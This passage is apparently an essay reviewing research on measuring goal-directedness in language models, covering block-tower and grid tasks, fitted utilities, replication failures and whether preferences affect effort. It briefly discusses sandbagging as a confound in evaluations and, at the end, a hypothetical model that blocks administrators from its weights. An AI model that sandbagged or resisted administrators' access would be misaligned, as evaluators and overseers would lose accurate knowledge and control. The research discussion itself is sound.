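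With four blocks, a random pair averages 15 cm and the tallest pair 17 cm. If a model could average 16.8 cm by making full use of its measuring ability, but its towers average 16.5 cm, it scores (16.5 − 15)/(16.8 − 15), or 0.83.

In another task, the model knows the blocks' heights and has to divide them into two towers as close to equal in height as possible. In a harder version, it also has to build the towers, while the program replaces one action in five with a random one and sometimes inserts an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia. The last task includes all of this and also requires the model to measure the blocks.

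Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and most didn't make full use of their abilities. Every model took fewer readings per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and wrote that it should probably take more readings, but didn't. The Gemini models usually did better when the researchers led them through the same steps one by one in a single conversation, so the length of the conversation doesn't explain most of the shortfall. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped, but it still didn't make full use of its abilities.

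According to the forum comment *GDM paper*, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.7 scored over 95% and GPT-4 over 70%. The commenter concludes that the test is mostly saturated, so it can't show whether later models are more goal-directed. Much more capable models have since replaced all eight, and most of them would probably score close to 1 on tasks with at most five blocks.

The shortfall in this test is a residual that counts against a goal, because the baseline is how a model would perform if it pursued the goal with all its ability. Suppose we instead used a baseline without goals, which takes the number of readings a model makes in the single-block task as the prediction for the tower task. The errors would all be in the same direction, and we could predict them from which task the model was doing. Under claim 2, that any structured residual marks a goal-directed system, taking too few readings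 would then be a sign of a goal.

Saving steps might itself be a goal. Everitt and colleagues point out that training may have taught models to keep their answers short and finish promptly, much as animals weigh other goals against saving energy. An investigator could check this by adding a command that returns ten readings at once. A model that was only saving steps should use the command and build better towers.

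Researchers using the score must also assume that a model performs as well as it can when they test its abilities separately. The forum comment suggests that an unexpectedly low score could be a warning sign of sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. But if the model also sandbagged on the separate tests, researchers would underestimate its abilities and its score would be too high.

### Mistakes on the model's own map

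A model may also fall short because it has misread its surroundings. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Raghu Arghal, Fade Chen and colleagues look for such errors inside the model. They gave OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B text drawings of grids with walls, ranging from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, and the model had to move one square at a time to a goal square.

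The researchers changed the grids in ways that kept the task equally hard. They reflected a grid, rotated it, flipped it along its diagonal, or swapped the start and the goal. None of these changes made a significant difference, so a simple habit such as favouring moves to the right can't explain the model's success.

In other tests, the model needed a key to open a locked door that blocked the way, and it fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs. Without the door, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasted moves were towards the key. When two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it, the model picked up the key 67% of the time.

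A predictor based only on the stated goal would miss these wasted moves, and a second goal, getting the key, would explain most of them. The second goal therefore seems to meet the standard of claim 3, which requires a goal to explain the residual's structure. But Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model has learned to associate keys with progress in games, which could make it move towards keys without pursuing them as a goal. An investigator could test this by putting a wall between the model and the key, so that reaching the key means first moving away from it. A model pursuing the key would go round the wall, while one that only tended to move towards keys would get stuck.

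The researchers then recorded the model's activations, the numbers its network computes while processing the text. They trained a small separate network to predict the contents of each grid square from these activations. It was right for about 70% of squares. On average, it placed both the goal and the model within two squares of their actual positions, but it was much worse at finding walls.

On average, 58% of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid would have been optimal if the decoded map had been accurate. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many of the model's failures come from an inaccurate internal representation of the grid, not from a lack of goal-directedness.

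The 58% is weaker evidence than it seems, because two of the four possible moves on an open grid often lead towards the goal, so many mistakes would count as optimal by luck even on a badly wrong map. The real grid also predicts the model's behaviour better than the decoded map does, since 87% of moves were optimal on the real grid and 83% on the decoded one. The researchers think this is because they reduced a blurred map to a single position for the goal and another for the model. When they allowed several candidate positions, the decoded maps accounted for more moves than the real grid, but allowing more positions also makes more moves fit.

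Plans were partly readable too. After the model had finished reasoning, a decoder correctly predicted its next move 66% of the time, compared with 42% before reasoning and 25% for a random guess. Decoding accuracy for the map fell from 75% to 60% over the same period.

It is less clear that the model uses the map. The researchers replaced some of its activations with activations from a grid where the goal or the model was somewhere else. This changed the model's moves only when they replaced activations in every layer at once, and only at the symbols that make up the grid or just before the answer. Replacing every layer's activations at the grid symbols is not very different from showing the model another grid. Changing a single layer at the places where they had read the map had no effect.

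Still, decoding the model's map can provide evidence of a goal that a record of moves can't. Wrong moves on a hard grid look like limited ability whether or not the model is trying to reach the goal. If the decoded map predicts those moves, but only on the assumption that the model is heading for the goal, then a goal and a false belief together explain the residual. Arghal and colleagues note that researchers have already read other high-level features from models' activations and used them to monitor and steer models. However, nobody has yet shown that the decoded maps cause this model's moves.

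### Utilities that predict forced choices

Block towers and grids test whether a model pursues a goal that someone gave it. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues looked for values that models have of their own. They asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving ten lives in the United States or ten in Nigeria, and fitted a utility to each outcome. The method, named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone, gives outcome i an average utility μᵢ and a spread σᵢ, and predicts that

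P(i over j) = Φ((μᵢ − μⱼ) / √(σᵢ² + σⱼ²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If two outcomes differ by 1 in average utility and both have a spread of 1, the model should choose the better one 76% of the time.

The main result, as Graham and colleagues summarise it, is that these utilities fitted larger models steadily better. The preferences were also largely transitive, so a model that preferred A to B and B to C generally preferred A to C. Developers had presumably not intended some of these preferences, such as valuing people of some nationalities above others. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the procedure with seven newer models, asking about countries, religions, animal species and policies. On average, the fitted utilities correctly predicted 94.4% of the choices left out of the fit.

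An investigator who analyzed only these choices would probably attribute goals to the models. The same would be true of any system that ranks options consistently, because the investigator infers the supposed goal from the choices themselves. A predictor without the utilities does no better than chance, and the utilities explain most of its errors, even in new data. But a program that always picked the country that comes first alphabetically would also have perfectly transitive preferences, and fitted utilities would predict nearly all of its choices.

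### A preference that disappeared

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) found in *Randomness, Not Representation* that the main results of *Utility Engineering* did not replicate when a model could say it was indifferent. In this test, GPT-4o always chose the neutral option.

Suppose that, when forced to choose, GPT-4o picks Nigeria over the United States 80% of the time. A coin-toss guess leaves 1 bit of uncertainty per choice and the fitted utilities leave 0.72 bits, so the apparent preference explains 0.28 bits, the same score as for the mouse that finds the cheese 80% of the time. If the model valued Nigerian lives more, it should still usually choose Nigeria when a neutral option is added, because being neutral would give up something it values. In fact, it always chooses the neutral option, so the rule "choose the neutral option" predicts every answer without reference to countries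 and leaves no residual.

The 0.28 bits would have been real structure and would have recurred in any number of new forced choices. More data of the same kind would only have made an investigator more confident that the model had a goal. Changing the available options showed that the preference depended on the model having to name a country.

This doesn't prove that GPT-4o treats all countries alike. Training may have taught it to answer such questions neutrally, and a slight leaning could still matter when it has to choose, for example between two job applicants. An investigator could let it choose between saving ten lives in one country, saving eleven in the other, and staying neutral. A model whose choices depend on the number of lives but not on nationality should save the eleven, while one that has learned to avoid comparing countries will probably stay neutral.

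Khan and colleagues also tested models on 180 ordinary survey questions that people in 15 countries had answered. Reversing the order of the answer options, or asking for a number instead of words, often changed a model's answers by more than the typical difference between countries. An investigator could easily mistake such an effect of format for one of the model's values.

### Editing the options

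A goal should also predict choices after one of the options improves. Someone who would rather fund a clinic than a library should still choose the clinic if it can treat twice as many patients. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested whether models' preferences behave like this. They took 100 of the outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and wrote three weaker and three stronger versions of each. Models compared all seven versions, including the original, with 30 fixed alternatives, 20 times per pair.

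A model should choose a better version over a given alternative at least as often as it chooses a worse one over the same alternative. The researchers counted how often this held at every step from the weakest version to the strongest.

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning helped every model, but larger models didn't consistently do better. Even the best model failed about a quarter of the time. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that earlier work overstated how coherent models' values are.

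The test counts a single small dip, such as from 50% to 48%, as a failure, even if the model's choices otherwise follow the order. But a model that always chose the fixed alternative would pass, because its choices would never go in the wrong direction. The percentages are therefore only a rough guide to how many of a model's preferences make sense.

The test does expose a gap in the fitted utilities, which give each outcome its own number and so predict nothing about an edited version of it, whereas a goal such as treating patients predicts that treating more patients is better. An investigator who checked the utilities only on new pairs of the original outcomes would find a small residual and conclude that the model has goals. Including the edited versions would make that conclusion much less certain.

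Preferences seem more stable when the options differ in only a few numbers. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), models chose between investments described by their expected return and risk. The results broadly support treating the models as agents with stable, measurable preferences. A simple trade-off between return and risk also predicts choices from new menus, which giving each option its own separate value can't do. But moving an investment to another place on the menu could change its apparent value. Adding a third investment that was clearly worse than one of the original two could also change how strongly a model preferred one of them to the other. People's choices between gambles also depend on the alternatives, so this dependence alone doesn't show that models lack preferences.

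### From preferences to conduct

People usually work harder for something they want. Zhou and Ackerman tested whether this is true of language models by asking them to write essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese. The prompt presented each task as a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. The model had ranked this outcome in the top third of its preferences in one version of the prompt and in the bottom third in the other. Three other language models judged which entry was better without knowing what the sponsor had promised.

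The researchers also changed the prompt in other ways, to make sure that the judges could detect a difference in effort.

| Prompt | Compared with | How often its entry won |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome the model ranks high | Outcome it ranks low | 51.2% |
| Strong appeal for effort | No appeal | 76.8% |
| "You are a world-class" writer | "You are a skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome | No outcome | 40.5% |

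The promised outcome made no reliable difference, even when it was saving 1,000 human lives. Letting the models reason before writing their essays didn't help either. They weren't already doing their best, since an appeal for effort clearly improved their work.

For these tasks, a residual analysis would reach the same conclusion as Zhou and Ackerman. A predictor given the task and the model but not the promised outcome would make some errors in predicting the quality of the work, and adding the model's ranking of outcomes would barely reduce them. But the same utilities had predicted 94.4% of forced choices. A residual analysis can therefore find a goal in a model's answers to questions about outcomes but none in the work the same model does to bring those outcomes about.

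The results for harmful outcomes are harder to interpret. Models wrote worse entries when winning would fund something harmful. This could mean they were trying to prevent harm, but harmful words in a prompt might also trigger something like a partial refusal. An investigator could reverse the promise, so that the sponsor funds the harmful cause only if the model's entry loses. A model trying to prevent harm should then write better than usual, while one reacting to the words should still write worse.

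Zhou and Ackerman did not test the most advanced models, because of the cost, and they accept that preferences might affect behaviour in other settings. They cite a study by Katarina Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences matched their donation advice and refusals but had mixed or no effects on task performance. Preferences may therefore affect a model's recommendations without affecting its effort on tasks.

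### Separating preferences from flaws

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) is probably the closest work to a residual analysis. It compares a baseline agent, which has the intended preferences and pursues them optimally, with a joint model that estimates both a language model's actual preferences and its flaws as a decision-maker. The joint model generally predicted new decisions better.

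The joint model's advantage could have come from the added flexibility of allowing for flaws. To check this, the researchers also kept the intended preferences fixed and estimated only the flaws. This reduced the advantage but did not eliminate it, which suggests that the language models' preferences differed from the intended ones.

This baseline, unlike one without goals, can show which goal a system departs from and in what direction. But the conclusion depends on the list of flaws. If the researchers had left out a flaw that the language models have, its effects could look like a difference in preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann identified this problem, and better predictions don't remove it.

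### Whether goals depend on the observer

Rajcic and Søgaard argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that such dependence is unavoidable. Before computing a score, an investigator has to decide which variables to include, what may count as a goal, and whether other agents react to the system. A mouse that runs to some cheese might be after that piece, any cheese, cheese now but not later, or relief from hunger. Different descriptions can lead to different scores. If, as Dennett held, a system has a goal when attributing that goal to it predicts its behavior well, several descriptions may be equally valid, each in its own context. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score measures how well a formal model fits a system, not an objective property of the system.

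They don't expect looking inside the system to settle the matter. A mouse might search for something yellow without being aware that it is looking for cheese, so what makes cheese its goal lies partly in its surroundings. They also cite evidence that mice keep track of their progress through a task and don't need to represent the goal explicitly. GPT-OSS-20B partly fits this picture, since the goal's position became harder to decode just before the model moved.

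The best reply is that scores are relative but not arbitrary. A car's speed depends on whether it is measured from the pavement or from another moving car, but everyone who uses the same reference point should get the same answer. Similarly, once investigators have agreed on a list of goals, a baseline predictor and a set of changes to make, the result depends on the system, for example on whether GPT-4o chooses the neutral option.

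Researchers could test several of Rajcic and Søgaard's questions about the mouse by experiment. They ask whether it would run after a new piece of cheese if it replaced the old one, and whether it would still go for cheese it could eat only later. Swapping the pieces would distinguish a mouse that wants a particular piece from one that wants any cheese. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* proposes using interventions to distinguish systems that merely appear to have goals from those with mechanisms that store information about a goal and keep it stable. Where researchers find such a mechanism, whether the system has a goal depends at least partly on the system itself.

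Rajcic and Søgaard accept a modest version of this reply. They don't object to using the measures as practical tools, as long as researchers state their assumptions and apply the measures only in suitable settings. They would prefer to put AI agents in realistic simulations and observe features such as persistence, without trying to define or detect goals. But someone still has to decide what counts as persistence, and they acknowledge that the simulations could become outdated as people use AI in new ways.

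Their objection is most convincing when two descriptions predict the same behaviour in every situation anyone has tried. For example, a language model that blocks administrators from accessing its weights might be protecting itself, or it might be applying a security rule from its training too broadly. An investigator could give the model the same control over another model's weights. If it guarded those just as strictly, the security rule would become more plausible, though the model might also be trying to protect other models.
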